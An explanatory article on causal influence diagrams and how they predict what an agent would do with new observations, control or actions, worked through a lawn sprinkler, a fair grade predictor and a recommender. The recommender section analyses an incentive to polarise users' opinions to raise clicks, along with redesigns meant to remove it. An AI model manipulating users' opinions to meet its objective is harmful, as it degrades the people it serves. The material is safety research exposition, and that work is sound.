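# Using causal influence diagrams to predict what an agent would do with new actions or observations

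## How a diagram represents an agent and the options it lacks

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent what an agent can observe, what it can do, what else happens around it and what counts as success. Its arrows run from causes to effects. An agent here is anything that acts as if it pursued a goal, such as a person, a company, a recommendation algorithm or a language model that browses the web. Decision analysts drew the first influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make good decisions. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have used a causal version to predict how machines will behave, including in situations where nobody has observed them yet.

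One such situation arises when an agent that people have watched act with one set of options gets new ones, such as a sensor or a tool. The actions and observations it would have after the upgrade are its *expanded option set*. Its past behaviour alone is not enough to predict how it would use the new options, because the record contains no case in which it had them. Suppose a man waters his lawn on days when the forecast is dry. He may want green grass and use the forecast to predict rain, in which case he would probably use a rain sensor if someone gave him one. Or he may be following an old habit, in which case he would leave the sensor unused. Both explanations fit the record. To predict what an agent would do, we also need an account of what it is after and how its surroundings work, and a diagram is a way to write that account down precisely enough to calculate with.

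### The lawn as a causal graph

The Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members study AI safety with causal models, often uses a man called Mr Jones as an example. *Causality a brief introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, starts with two variables, his sprinkler and his grass, and an arrow from the sprinkler to the grass. This is a *causal graph*, which has one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The arrows never form a loop. Every node has a *mechanism*, a rule that gives the probability of each of its values given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to be green if the sprinkler is on and has a 30% chance of being green if it is off. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any combination. Green grass with the sprinkler off has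 probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and adding the 0.3 for green grass with the sprinkler on gives 0.51 for green grass overall.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, or replaces its mechanism, and leaves every other mechanism alone. If a neighbour switches the sprinkler on, written do(S = on), it runs with certainty instead of 30% of the time, and the grass is always green. If the neighbour paints the grass green instead, the sprinkler still runs 30% of the time. But someone who only sees that the grass is green should raise the probability that the sprinkler ran to 0.30/0.51, or about 59%. The joint probabilities alone cannot distinguish painting the grass from seeing it green, because they factor equally well as P(S)P(G | S) or P(G)P(S | G). The direction of the arrow determines which mechanism the paint replaces. This matters for expanded option sets because an agent that gains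 control of a variable can set what it could previously at most observe.

A *structural causal model* goes further by moving all the chance into background variables. Each remaining variable is then a deterministic function of its parents and its background variable, so we can ask what would have happened on a particular day if something had been different. Suppose rain is in the background, with a probability of 30%. The sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, and the grass is green only if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Today the sprinkler ran and the grass is green. Would it have been green without the sprinkler? Since the sprinkler ran, there was no rain, so the probability of rain drops from 30% to 0%. If we keep that updated background and switch the sprinkler off by intervention, the grass gets no water and would not have been green. This method requires knowing the deterministic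 functions, which Hammond and colleagues concede are often hard to find in practice.

### Adding the agent

A causal influence diagram adds a decision-maker to the causal graph by sorting the nodes into *decision nodes* for what the agent chooses, *utility nodes* for what it is trying to maximise, and *chance nodes* for everything else. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the diagram as a directed graph without loops whose nodes divide into these three kinds, with no arrows leading out of a utility node. Arrows into a decision node are *information links*, which show what the agent knows when it decides.

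Everitt, Fox and colleagues draw a fuller diagram of Mr Jones's decision. The weather influences both the forecast and the grass. Before he decides about the sprinkler, Mr Jones sees the forecast and whether the morning newspaper has arrived. The grass is the utility node.

```
weather   → forecast → sprinkler → grass
weather   → grass
newspaper → sprinkler
```

Unlike the other nodes, the sprinkler has no mechanism. The model lists its possible values but doesn't specify how the agent chooses among them. A *policy*, usually written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. An *optimal policy* maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes. Once a policy is in place, the diagram is an ordinary causal model again, and one can intervene on it as before. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that takes the arrows, the decision's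 possible values and the mechanisms of the other nodes, and returns an optimal policy.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. The grass is green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Green grass is worth 10 to Mr Jones and a day's watering costs him 5, so the utility node now combines the colour of the grass with the water bill. He would net 5 a day if he always watered and an average of 3 if he never did. If he uses the forecast, he waters after a dry one and gets 5. After a wet forecast the chance of rain is about 63%, so he leaves the sprinkler off and gets 6.3 on average. This policy yields an average of 5.5 a day, the most he can achieve with any policy available to him.

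### Which variables carry information about which

These diagrams are appealing largely because some conclusions follow from the arrows alone, without numbers. We can draw these conclusions using *d-separation*, a test of whether learning the value of one variable could reveal anything about another, given what we already know. The test relies on three small patterns of arrows, all of which appear in the lawn example.

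In a *chain*, such as weather → forecast → sprinkler, knowing either end gives information about the other unless the middle is already known. A neighbour who hears the sprinkler can guess that the day is dry. If the neighbour has already read the forecast, they learn nothing more about the weather from the sound, because Mr Jones used only the forecast to decide whether to run the sprinkler.

In a *fork*, forecast ← weather → grass, the two ends share a cause. If the sprinkler is held at one setting, the forecast has no effect on the grass, but a wet forecast is still evidence of green grass because the weather affects both. For someone who already knows the weather, the forecast adds no information about the grass.

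A *collider* works the other way round, because knowing its middle variable, or anything further downstream, opens a path that was closed. In weather → grass ← sprinkler, suppose for now that the sprinkler runs on a random timer, so whether it ran is unrelated to whether it rained. Anyone who sees green grass and learns that the sprinkler was off can then conclude that it rained.

Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked. A path is blocked if it contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is known, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is known. D-separated variables are independent whatever the probabilities in the diagram. If a path is open, the variables are dependent for *some* choice of probabilities, but not necessarily for the actual ones. A purely graphical analysis can therefore indicate an incentive where the actual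 probabilities produce none, as Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*.

The newspaper's only path to the grass runs through Mr Jones's own decision, which he knows, so by this test an optimal policy can ignore the newspaper. The forecast has an open path to the grass through the weather, so he may well use it.

### New observations, new control, new actions

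There are three ways to show in Mr Jones's diagram an option that he lacks, and they require different amounts of extra knowledge from the person drawing it.

The easiest option to add is a *new observation*, which takes one arrow from the observed variable to the decision. If Mr Jones can see the actual weather before he chooses, he waters on exactly the dry days and averages a utility of 6.5 instead of 5.5. The forecast he used to rely on drops out of his optimal policy, because he now knows the weather, which is the middle of the fork. The rest of the model stays the same, since the sprinkler is a decision and has no mechanism that the new arrow could disrupt. The observed variable must not lie downstream of the decision, because the arrow would then create a loop. Mr Jones cannot choose today's watering by looking at tomorrow's grass. The gain in utility from an observation is the *value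 of information*. A textbook section, *The Value of Information and Control*, does a similar calculation for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Knowing the weather for certain raises the best attainable score from 77 to 91, so the information is worth 14. For a lone agent this value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it sees. It can be negative when other agents are present. Everitt and colleagues mention an adversary who behaves more cautiously on learning that the agent has better information.

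*New control* means that the agent gets to choose how some variable is set. One can redraw a chance node as a decision node, as the textbook does, or keep the node and let the agent pick a new mechanism for it, as in *Agent Incentives*. The extra utility this brings is the *value of control*. If Mr Jones could control the weather, he would have rain every day and score 10. If he could choose only how the forecast is produced, he would make it copy the weather and score 6.5. This second result requires that the new mechanism have access to the weather. Without that access, he could learn nothing about the weather from the forecast, so he would go back to watering every day and score 5, which is less than before he took control. The textbook has a similar example with a fire alarm. An agent that controls the smoke and can see the fire while doing so raises its expected score from −22.6 to −2.0.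 If it has to control the smoke without seeing the fire, its expected score falls to −23.2, because smoke that it sets itself no longer warns it of fire.

A *new action* is one more value for the decision node. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, model an agent's freedom as the set of values its decision variable can take, which for Mr Jones are "watering" and "not watering". Suppose he also has a drip setting that costs 1 and turns dry grass green half the time. His best policy is now full watering after a dry forecast and the drip after a wet one, for an average of 5.82. If the drip costs 2 instead, he never uses it. The graph is the same in both cases, and the same as before the drip was added, so no test based on arrows and paths can distinguish them. Unlike a new information link, a new action requires the modeller to specify how every variable directly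 downstream of the decision responds to the new value, and to draw any new route by which the action works, such as a phone call to a neighbour with a hose.

Real upgrades often add both actions and observations. In the textbook's alarm problem, checking for smoke lowers the agent's utility by 20 and has no direct benefit. After a report of people leaving the building, the optimal policy is still to check, because the agent can act on what it finds. Similarly, an AI system with a new search tool gains the action of searching and an observation that depends on what it searched for.

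### Pre-policy and post-policy changes

These calculations all assume that Mr Jones works out a new best policy for each new diagram. Suppose he instead uses an automatic controller that was trained on past seasons and has learnt to water after a dry forecast. If an engineer then adds a sensor for the actual weather, the diagram shows that an optimal agent would score 6.5 with it. The controller will keep scoring 5.5 until someone retrains it, because its policy doesn't use the sensor.

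An agent can adapt its policy to a *pre-policy* change but not to a *post-policy* change, which comes after the policy is fixed. MacDermott and colleagues make the distinction exact by giving each node a *mechanism node*, which represents how the node's value is determined. The sprinkler's mechanism node is Mr Jones's policy, and an arrow runs to it from the grass's mechanism node. If someone replaces his lawn with a variety that needs less water and tells him, he will water less. This change is an intervention on the grass's mechanism node, so it is pre-policy. No such arrow runs to his policy from the grass node itself, so an intervention there is post-policy, and he cannot adapt his policy to it.

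A fixed policy can still react to a post-policy change if the change affects something the agent observes, but the agent cannot revise the policy. If the rain stops for good, the forecasts turn mostly dry and the controller waters more often. On the 20% of days when the forecast wrongly predicts rain, though, it leaves the sprinkler off and the grass goes brown. It averages 4, whereas an agent that had adapted to the new climate would water daily and get 5. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a thermostat's output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat increases its output and chills the room further.

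If a system's training has ended, a prediction about what it would do with new options must therefore state how its policy could change. The most obvious way is to retrain it with the new option. A system that plans afresh at each decision may adapt without retraining, and a language model can learn some things from its prompt, so a sentence describing a new tool may have some of the effect of training. Such cases fall between the two definitions. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) identifies a related gap in earlier work on several agents, which assumed that each intervention was either fully visible to all the agents before they chose their decision rules or invisible to all of them.

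### From decision aid to prediction

Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented influence diagrams for human clients. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and recall that a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Their original paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), circulated as a 1981 technical report until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005. Its abstract presents the diagram as a description that computers can process and that people "in all walks of life" can understand. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, writes that the team also wanted to free analysts from tedious bookkeeping and to involve decision makers in the analysis.

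From early on, decision analysts asked about options a client lacked, such as how much the client would pay for a market survey or for control over a supplier. Matheson and Matheson's *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* treats both observation and control as interventions that modify the structure of the original problem. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2016) describes all of decision analysis as working out which interventions people want to make in the world.

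Earlier researchers used graphical tests mainly to remove useless information links from a diagram and so find the best policy faster. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind applied the same mathematics to a machine that somebody else has built, to work out what it has an incentive to observe or influence, including things its designers never connected to it. For a client making a decision, a positive value of information means that a survey may be worth buying. When the agent is a machine, the same result helps predict what it would try to observe. Sometimes that prediction is also a warning, because the diagram only approximates the world and the agent may find a route its designers left out. The paper compares this to a poker player sneaking a look at an opponent's cards. Psychologists had already used diagrams with causal arrows to model how people decide, as Everitt and colleagues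 note in *Agent Incentives*, where they say that they "invert the perspective" of the older tradition. They also require every arrow to be causal, which ordinary influence diagrams do not.

### What every prediction assumes

A prediction of this kind needs a correct graph, a known objective and an agent that optimises it.

The graph is easiest to trust where it describes the machine itself. *Agent Incentives* points out that many of the arrows come directly from design decisions. Engineers know which inputs they connected and how they compute the score, but they know much less about how users, patients or markets respond. The choice of variables can also go wrong. In the discussion under *Causality a brief introduction*, a reader imagines a sprinkler that should run only when a violet cube lies on the lawn. Someone puts out a cube covered in a fine mix of red and blue paint. It looks violet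 to a person, but the sensor does not register it as violet, so the sprinkler stays off and the grass dies. A reply correctly says that the person and the sensor were measuring different variables, but a diagram with a single node labelled "violet cube" would have hidden this. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, take up the question of which parts of a system should have a decision node.

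Developers who wrote a trained system's reward function may still not know its objective. Levine warns that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in environments unlike the one it was trained in. They also cannot infer the goal from the agent's behaviour without further assumptions, because the same behaviour is compatible with many pairings of a goal and a model of the world.

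The 2019 paper concedes that assuming perfect rationality is "almost always unrealistic". But it argues that behaviour approaches rationality as intelligence increases, so the optimal policy at least indicates the direction in which an agent's incentives push it. That seems reasonable for predicting a direction, but much less so for predicting a number. The argument also leaves out the agent's beliefs, which the paper lists among its limitations, along with the assumption that the agent reasons causally. An agent optimises within its *world model*, the causal model of its surroundings that it acts as if it held, which may differ from the analyst's diagram. If Mr Jones thinks his new weather sensor is broken, he will go on reading the forecast and scoring 5.5, even if the diagram has an arrow from the weather to his decision.

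## A grade predictor given a new input

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the effects of a new observation with a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The university wants accurate predictions, but it doesn't want the system to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The predictor's inputs are each applicant's high school and gender. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects their grades through the quality of their education. Gender has no effect on grades in this example.

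```
race        → high school → education → grade → accuracy
high school → predicted grade → accuracy
gender      → predicted grade
```

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The predictor can't change anyone's schooling or grades, so the analysis concerns only which variables it takes into account. Suppose the university considers adding race as an input. The questions of whether the predictor would use race and whether race already affects its predictions have opposite answers in this diagram.

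### Which inputs an optimal predictor needs

An observation is *material* if the agent's maximum expected utility is lower without it. Checking this directly requires numbers, but another test uses only the diagram's arrows. An observation is *requisite* if it has an open path to some utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

The high school passes this test because it leads to accuracy through education and grade, and the predictor observes neither. Gender fails the test, as its only arrow runs into the predicted grade, a collider that is among the known variables. Knowing the predicted grade opens a path from gender to the high school, but the high school is also known, which closes the path.

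A nonrequisite observation is never material. An optimal policy that uses gender can be changed to treat every applicant as a woman and still score as well, because gender carries no information about accuracy given the school and the prediction. Everitt and colleagues show that the same change works for all the nonrequisite inputs at once.

The converse is that every requisite observation is material for some choice of numbers, which the proof has to supply. In the simplest case, a fair coin sits at the source of the open path, each variable on the path copies it, and the agent scores 1 if its decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. It scores 1 on average with the observation and 0.5 without it. If the path contains a collider, the agent has to combine what it sees. For example, it might see one coin and a signal showing whether that coin matches a second, hidden coin, and score 1 for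 naming the hidden coin's side. Neither input helps alone, but together they give the answer. Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 proof attempt showed only that utility could depend statistically on the observation. That isn't enough, because an agent can learn something relevant and still have no reason to decide differently.

*Value of information* extends materiality to variables the agent doesn't yet observe. You can test such a variable by adding an arrow from it to the decision and checking whether it is requisite in the new diagram. While the predictor observes the high school, race fails this test, because the school lies in the middle of the chain from race to grades and observing it blocks the chain. If the university hides the school from the predictor, the school no longer blocks the chain, and race can have value.

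### What race is worth

An invented cohort shows the size of the effect. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. An applicant attends a good school with probability 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The probability of a high grade is 0.9 after a good school and 0.3 after any other school, regardless of race. The predictor guesses "high" or "low" and earns 1 for a correct guess.

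If the predictor observes the school, its best policy is to guess high after a good school, which is right 90% of the time, and low otherwise, which is right 70% of the time, for an average of 0.8. If it has no inputs, its best policy is to guess high for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. If it observes only race, the chance of a high grade is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 in group A and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 in group B. The predictor therefore guesses high for everyone in A and low for everyone in B, and scores (0.78 + 0.58)/2 = 0.68.

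| Inputs | Accuracy | Group A guessed high | Group B guessed high |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| race | 0.68 | 100% | 0% |
| school | 0.80 | 80% | 20% |
| school and race | 0.80 | 80% | 20% |

The value of observing race is 0.08 when the predictor can't see the school and zero when it can. So removing one input can make another useful. If the university hides the school but the predictor can still see race or a close proxy for it, the gap between the groups widens from 60 percentage points to 100.

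### When race already affects the prediction

When the school is an input, adding race would not improve the predictions, yet the predictor still predicts a high grade four times as often for group A as for group B. *Response incentives* capture this indirect influence of race. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. Such an intervention is a post-policy change, whereas value of information concerns a pre-policy change.

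The *minimal reduction* of a diagram is the graph left after deleting the arrows into the decision from all nonrequisite observations. A variable can have a response incentive exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from it to the decision. In the university's diagram, the arrow from gender is deleted, but the path race → high school → predicted grade remains.

If there is no such path, some optimal policy uses only requisite inputs, and changing the variable cannot affect any of them. If there is a path, the coin game again provides suitable numbers. The variable acts as a switch that is normally on, and the input goes blank when it is off. While the switch is on, an optimal policy matches the coin every time. When the switch is off, the policy cannot tell how the coin landed, so some of its decisions must differ from those it would have made with the switch on.

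Hiding the school therefore removes the response incentive on race but gives race a positive value of information. Everitt and colleagues present this redesign as the most important change for a university worried about unfairness. In the invented cohort, though, the predictor loses a quarter of its accuracy and predicts high grades for everybody, so it can't help the university choose whom to admit. It is also wrong about 58% of group B, compared with 26% when the school was an input.

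### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness* in 2017 as a standard for decisions about people. A policy meets it if, for any applicant, the probability of each decision would have been the same had the applicant's race (or other sensitive attribute) been different. The comparison holds the applicant's background circumstances fixed and updates the variables in the model that the change affects.

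In the invented cohort, 80% of all applicants would attend a good school if they were in group A, and only 20% would if they were in group B. So of the group A applicants who went to good schools, at most a quarter would still have done so as members of group B. At least 75% of them would have received the opposite prediction, so the policy is counterfactually unfair.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Without a response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, and such a policy is fair. Conversely, if a fair optimal policy exists, it may choose at random, so its individual decisions could vary with the attribute even though their probabilities don't. But the set of decisions it might take in a given situation can't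 vary with the attribute. A new policy that always takes the first decision in that set, using one fixed order for all possible decisions, is still optimal and doesn't respond to the attribute, so there is no response incentive.

This is more informative than Kusner and colleagues' graphical test, under which unfairness is possible whenever the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. Both race and gender are ancestors of the predicted grade, but only race has a response incentive, so an optimal predictor can ignore gender.

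*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020), which first proved the theorem, applies it to a predictor of car accidents whose only inputs are a driver's address and marital status. Race affects where people live, and the address affects how many accidents get recorded, though not how many happen. Age affects accidents but neither input. Marital status affects nothing relevant. Only race has a response incentive. This incentive exists because the system is scored against training data on recorded accidents, so an analyst who drew the diagram with true accidents as the target would have missed it.

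Such an influence may not be unfair. Critics of counterfactual fairness object that it condemns decisions in which race acts only through a factor that the decision-maker may legitimately use, as an insurer might use an address. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the agent's reason for using the factor should count. They discuss a study of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Two universities might both consider an applicant's choice of department, one to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other to skew the balance of men and women by using department as a stand-in for gender. Gender affects admission by the same route in both, but only the second university would gain from knowing an applicant's gender.

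Carey and colleagues count unfairness as incentivised only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The grade predictor passes this standard whether the school is visible, since race then has no value of information, or hidden, since race then has no response incentive. That seems lenient towards the first design, which has a 60-point gap between the groups. The standard also requires knowing the decision-maker's objective. A developer may know what score a system was trained on, but an outsider comparing the two universities' decisions might see no difference between them.

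### From a possible incentive to a trained system

If the graph shows an incentive, that incentive exists for some numerical values in the model, but not necessarily all. Suppose the university hides the applicant's school and race from the predictor but gives it their postcode, which indicates the right racial group 75% of the time. The postcode is requisite because it has an open path to grades through race and school. But even for applicants whose postcode indicates group B, the chance of a high grade is 0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.51. The best guess is still "high" for everyone, so the postcode doesn't improve the predictor's accuracy. If the postcode were right 90% of the time, that chance would fall to about 0.46, the predictor would guess "low" for those applicants, and its accuracy would rise from 0.6 to 0.644.

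This affects how often the graph overestimates incentives. The 2019 paper cites as reassurance Christopher Meek's theorem that variables with an open path between them are dependent for almost all choices of probabilities, and it anticipates a similar result for incentives. The postcode is a counterexample for value of information. It has no value at any accuracy from about 22% to 78%, although it is independent of race only at exactly 50%, because the predictor can make only two guesses and weak evidence doesn't change which is better. If the predictor had to state a probability and lost points in proportion to the square of its error, any dependence would give the postcode some value.

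Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strengths of incentives. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the gain from extra information, expressed as a ratio, that holds for any payoffs that are never negative. In its example, a used car is equally likely to be good or bad, and an inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff. The same limit holds for the grade predictor, because any policy that uses an input earns no more than the always-high and always-low policies combined. Using race raises the predictor's score from 0.6 to 0.68, a factor of about 1.13. Such a limit is useful when a privacy rule has to be fixed before anyone knows what a system will optimise, but it may be far above the real gain.

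A negative result is stronger in that it holds for any probabilities that fit the graph, so a predictor with badly wrong probabilities but the right arrows would still not need gender. But it shows only that *some* optimal policy ignores gender. If exactly half the applicants from poor schools got high grades, a policy that guessed high for the women among them and low for the men would be as accurate as any other, so it would also be optimal.

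A trained predictor is also rarely optimal, because it learns from a limited sample in which gender and grades may be correlated by chance. If the invented cohort's training data contained only six women from poor schools, there would be a 7% chance that at least four of them had high grades. If so, a system that fitted those records closely would learn to predict high grades for such women, and its world model would have an arrow that the real world lacks. Everitt and colleagues support their criteria with proofs rather than experiments on trained predictors, so they don't show how often this happens. To use the criteria on a real system, one would have to change the sensitive attribute, along with whatever depends on it, and check whether the predictions change.

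The value of 0.08 for race also assumes that the predictor is retrained with race as an input, since an already trained predictor would ignore the new column. Developers may unintentionally supply the same information through a correlated input, such as the reliable postcode. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues recommend checking value of information early in the design process.

### More than one decision

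Many systems make a series of decisions, and an earlier decision may affect the information available to a later one. Suppose one program reads the applicant's school and puts a flag on the file, and a second program then reads both the school and the flag and predicts the grade. Both programs have the objective of making the prediction accurate. The second program doesn't need the flag, because the flag depends only on the school, which the program already reads. Once the arrow from the flag to the prediction is deleted, the flag can't affect accuracy, so the first program no longer needs the school, and the arrow from the school to the flag can be deleted too. With several decisions, one therefore has to keep deleting nonrequisite arrows until none remain. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result.

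Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that an arrow deleted in this way never carries valuable information. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved the converse in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022). If an arrow from a chance node to a decision survives, the observation has positive value for some choice of numbers.

The coin game for a single decision doesn't prove this, because a later decision can make an earlier observation redundant. Suppose the score depends on whether the second decision matches a coin that the agent can observe at both decisions. The first decision could pass on the coin's value, but it doesn't need to, because the agent can also observe the coin at the second. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this problem by adding a second task. The first decision determines which of two hidden bits the agent observes at the second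 decision, where it earns a point by correctly stating a bit's value and position. The agent can be sure only of the bit it observed, so its answer reveals which bit the first decision selected. It earns another point if that selection matches the coin. To be certain of both points, the agent has to observe the coin at the first decision.

The theorem covers *soluble* diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each can be found without knowing the rules used for earlier ones. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions always satisfies this condition, and some forgetful agents do too. The theorem doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions, for which the deletion test can give the wrong answer. For example, if an agent chooses twice and its score depends only on the two choices, the first choice counts as requisite for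 the second, even though the agent can plan both in advance and gains nothing by remembering the first.

Solubility fails if the second program can see the flag but not the school, because the best response to a flag then depends on the first program's rule for assigning it. If the first program flags good schools, the second can reach an accuracy of 0.8, compared with only 0.6 without the flag. The past decision is valuable here because it carries information that the agent no longer has. Race also still affects the prediction through the flag, even though the second program never sees the school.

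In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim published a more powerful test for observations that an agent can safely ignore in diagrams like this, but nobody has shown that it finds all of them. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) made partial progress in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. One of the test's conditions requires, roughly, that the rules behind certain decisions carry no further information about the outcome once those decisions and the other relevant observations are known. They prove that if this condition fails for every observation in a diagram, and each observation also passes the basic single-decision tests, then every observation is material for some choice of numbers. To stop one decision from passing the answer to another, their proof makes the message too long to be passed in full. Whether the test's other conditions are also necessary remains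 open. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, extends the study of forgetful agents to settings with several such agents.

Calculating the value of memory is harder still. Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether perfect information could improve a score by at least a given factor is NP-complete for an agent that forgets nothing. Answers to NP-complete problems are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find, though existing solvers often work well in practice. The corresponding problem for a forgetful agent given perfect memory is in a class believed to be harder, where even checking a proposed answer can be intractable.

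## A recommender that can change its users' opinions

Everitt and colleagues' second example is a system that chooses posts for a social media feed. The grade predictor could learn about applicants but not change them. The recommender can do both, because what people read affects their opinions, and their opinions affect what they click on. Its designers want it to get clicks by matching posts to each user's interests, not by polarising users until their behaviour is easier to predict.

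```
original opinions → model of opinions → posts shown → clicks
original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks
posts shown → influenced opinions
```

The posts shown are the decision and the clicks are the utility. The recommender can't observe opinions directly, so it relies on a model of them.

Suppose every user starts out calm and the recommender has two posts to choose from. Any user clicks the neutral post with probability 0.5. The polarising post inflames half the users who see it, before they decide whether to click. Inflamed users click it with probability 0.8 and calm users with probability 0.4, so it gets an average of 0.6 clicks per user. An optimal recommender therefore shows everyone the polarising post.

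### Control the recommender would gain from

The value of control, which for Mr Jones and the weather came from comparing two scores, can be written as a formula. If π is the agent's policy and g is the new mechanism it picks for a variable X, then:

```
value of control of X = (max over π and g of E[U]) − (max over π of E[U])
```

The new mechanism can use only the inputs that X already had. If the recommender could set opinions directly, it would inflame everyone, show the polarising post and get 0.8 clicks per user. Controlling opinions would therefore add a further 0.2 clicks per user.

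As with information, the arrows alone show where control could be valuable. A variable can have positive value of control exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from it to the utility. Without such a path, changing the variable could affect the utility only through an observation that some optimal policy ignores, which is why Mr Jones would gain nothing from controlling the newspaper. If there is a path, then for some choice of numbers control either raises the utility directly or gives the agent better information. In the recommender's diagram every variable has a path to clicks, so even the original opinions, which were formed before the recommender chose anything, could be worth controlling.

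In 2019, the DeepMind researchers used value of control to test whether an agent has an incentive to influence something. By that test, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign on the first move, because it would win immediately if it could choose the opponent's reply. But the program can only move its own pieces, so the test is little help in predicting how it will play. In 2020, the researchers narrowed the definition to include only influence the agent can have through its own decision.

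### Control it already has

The narrower concept is the *instrumental control incentive*, and its definition uses a *nested counterfactual*, a hypothetical whose starting point is the result of another hypothetical. Let X_d be the value X would have had if the agent had made some other decision, d. Now suppose X takes that value while everything else responds to the decision the agent really made. X has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, this substitution can change the expected utility:

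```
E[U with X set to X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]
```

For the recommender, this means combining one post with the opinions that the other would have produced.

| Post shown | Opinions as they would be after | Clicks per user |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral post | 0.5 |
| neutral | polarising post | 0.5 |
| polarising | neutral post | 0.4 |
| polarising | polarising post | 0.6 |

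The optimal policy, which shows the polarising post, earns 0.6. It would earn only 0.4 if opinions stayed as the neutral post leaves them, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The neutral post earns 0.5, so the polarising post does better only because its effect on opinions adds 0.2.

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same test as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

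This incentive is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X, so X_d is the same as X, or X can't affect the utility, so replacing X changes nothing. When the path exists, the incentive arises if each variable on the path copies the one before it. Such a path runs through influenced opinions but not original opinions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can bring about an outcome intentionally only if the same kind of path exists.

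Whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers in the model. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system with little power to influence people will probably have no incentive to try. In the click example, the polarising post earns more clicks than the neutral one only if it inflames more than a quarter of users. If it inflamed only 10%, it would earn 0.44 clicks and the recommender would show the neutral post. Opinions would then have no instrumental control incentive, because calm and inflamed users click the neutral post equally often.

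But the value of controlling opinions would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. So the less influence this recommender has, the more it would gain from being able to set opinions. It would show only neutral posts, and that record would be a poor guide to what it would do if it had more persuasive posts or could write its own.

### Scoring the recommender on the original opinions

Designers can do little to stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can choose how to score the recommender. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring it on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions, instead of on actual clicks.

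```
original opinions → model of original opinions → posts shown → predicted clicks
model of original opinions → predicted clicks
original opinions → influenced opinions
posts shown → influenced opinions
```

Influenced opinions no longer have a path to the utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has one on predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to find posts the user would like. In the example, predicted clicks are now 0.5 for the neutral post and 0.4 for the polarising one, so the recommender picks the neutral post and the site loses 0.1 clicks per user.

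The effect can be larger over a series of posts. In the discussion under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a commenter imagines a recommender that chooses a series of five posts, each linked from the one before. Users follow a link to a cat post half the time. They follow a first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they follow every later link. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts just under 1. A recommender scored on the users' original opinions would value the panda series at about 0.66 clicks and choose the cat series.

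This works only if the model predicts what users would click with their original opinions. If the designers train it on ordinary click records, it will learn that the polarising post earns 0.6, and the recommender will again have an incentive to change users' opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on posts offered individually, which removes the influence of earlier posts. But a post can still influence whether the user clicks on it, and this is the whole effect in the two-post example. The commenter adds that showing each user only one post would leave very little training data. A company would have to pool clicks from many users, and it would then be hard to tell a person's original opinions from those they formed after using the site.

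Even with a perfect prediction, the diagram would still have an arrow from posts to opinions. Suppose calm users clicked the polarising post 55% of the time instead of 40%. The redesigned recommender would then choose it over the neutral post for its click rate alone, and would inflame half its users as a side effect.

### Path-specific objectives

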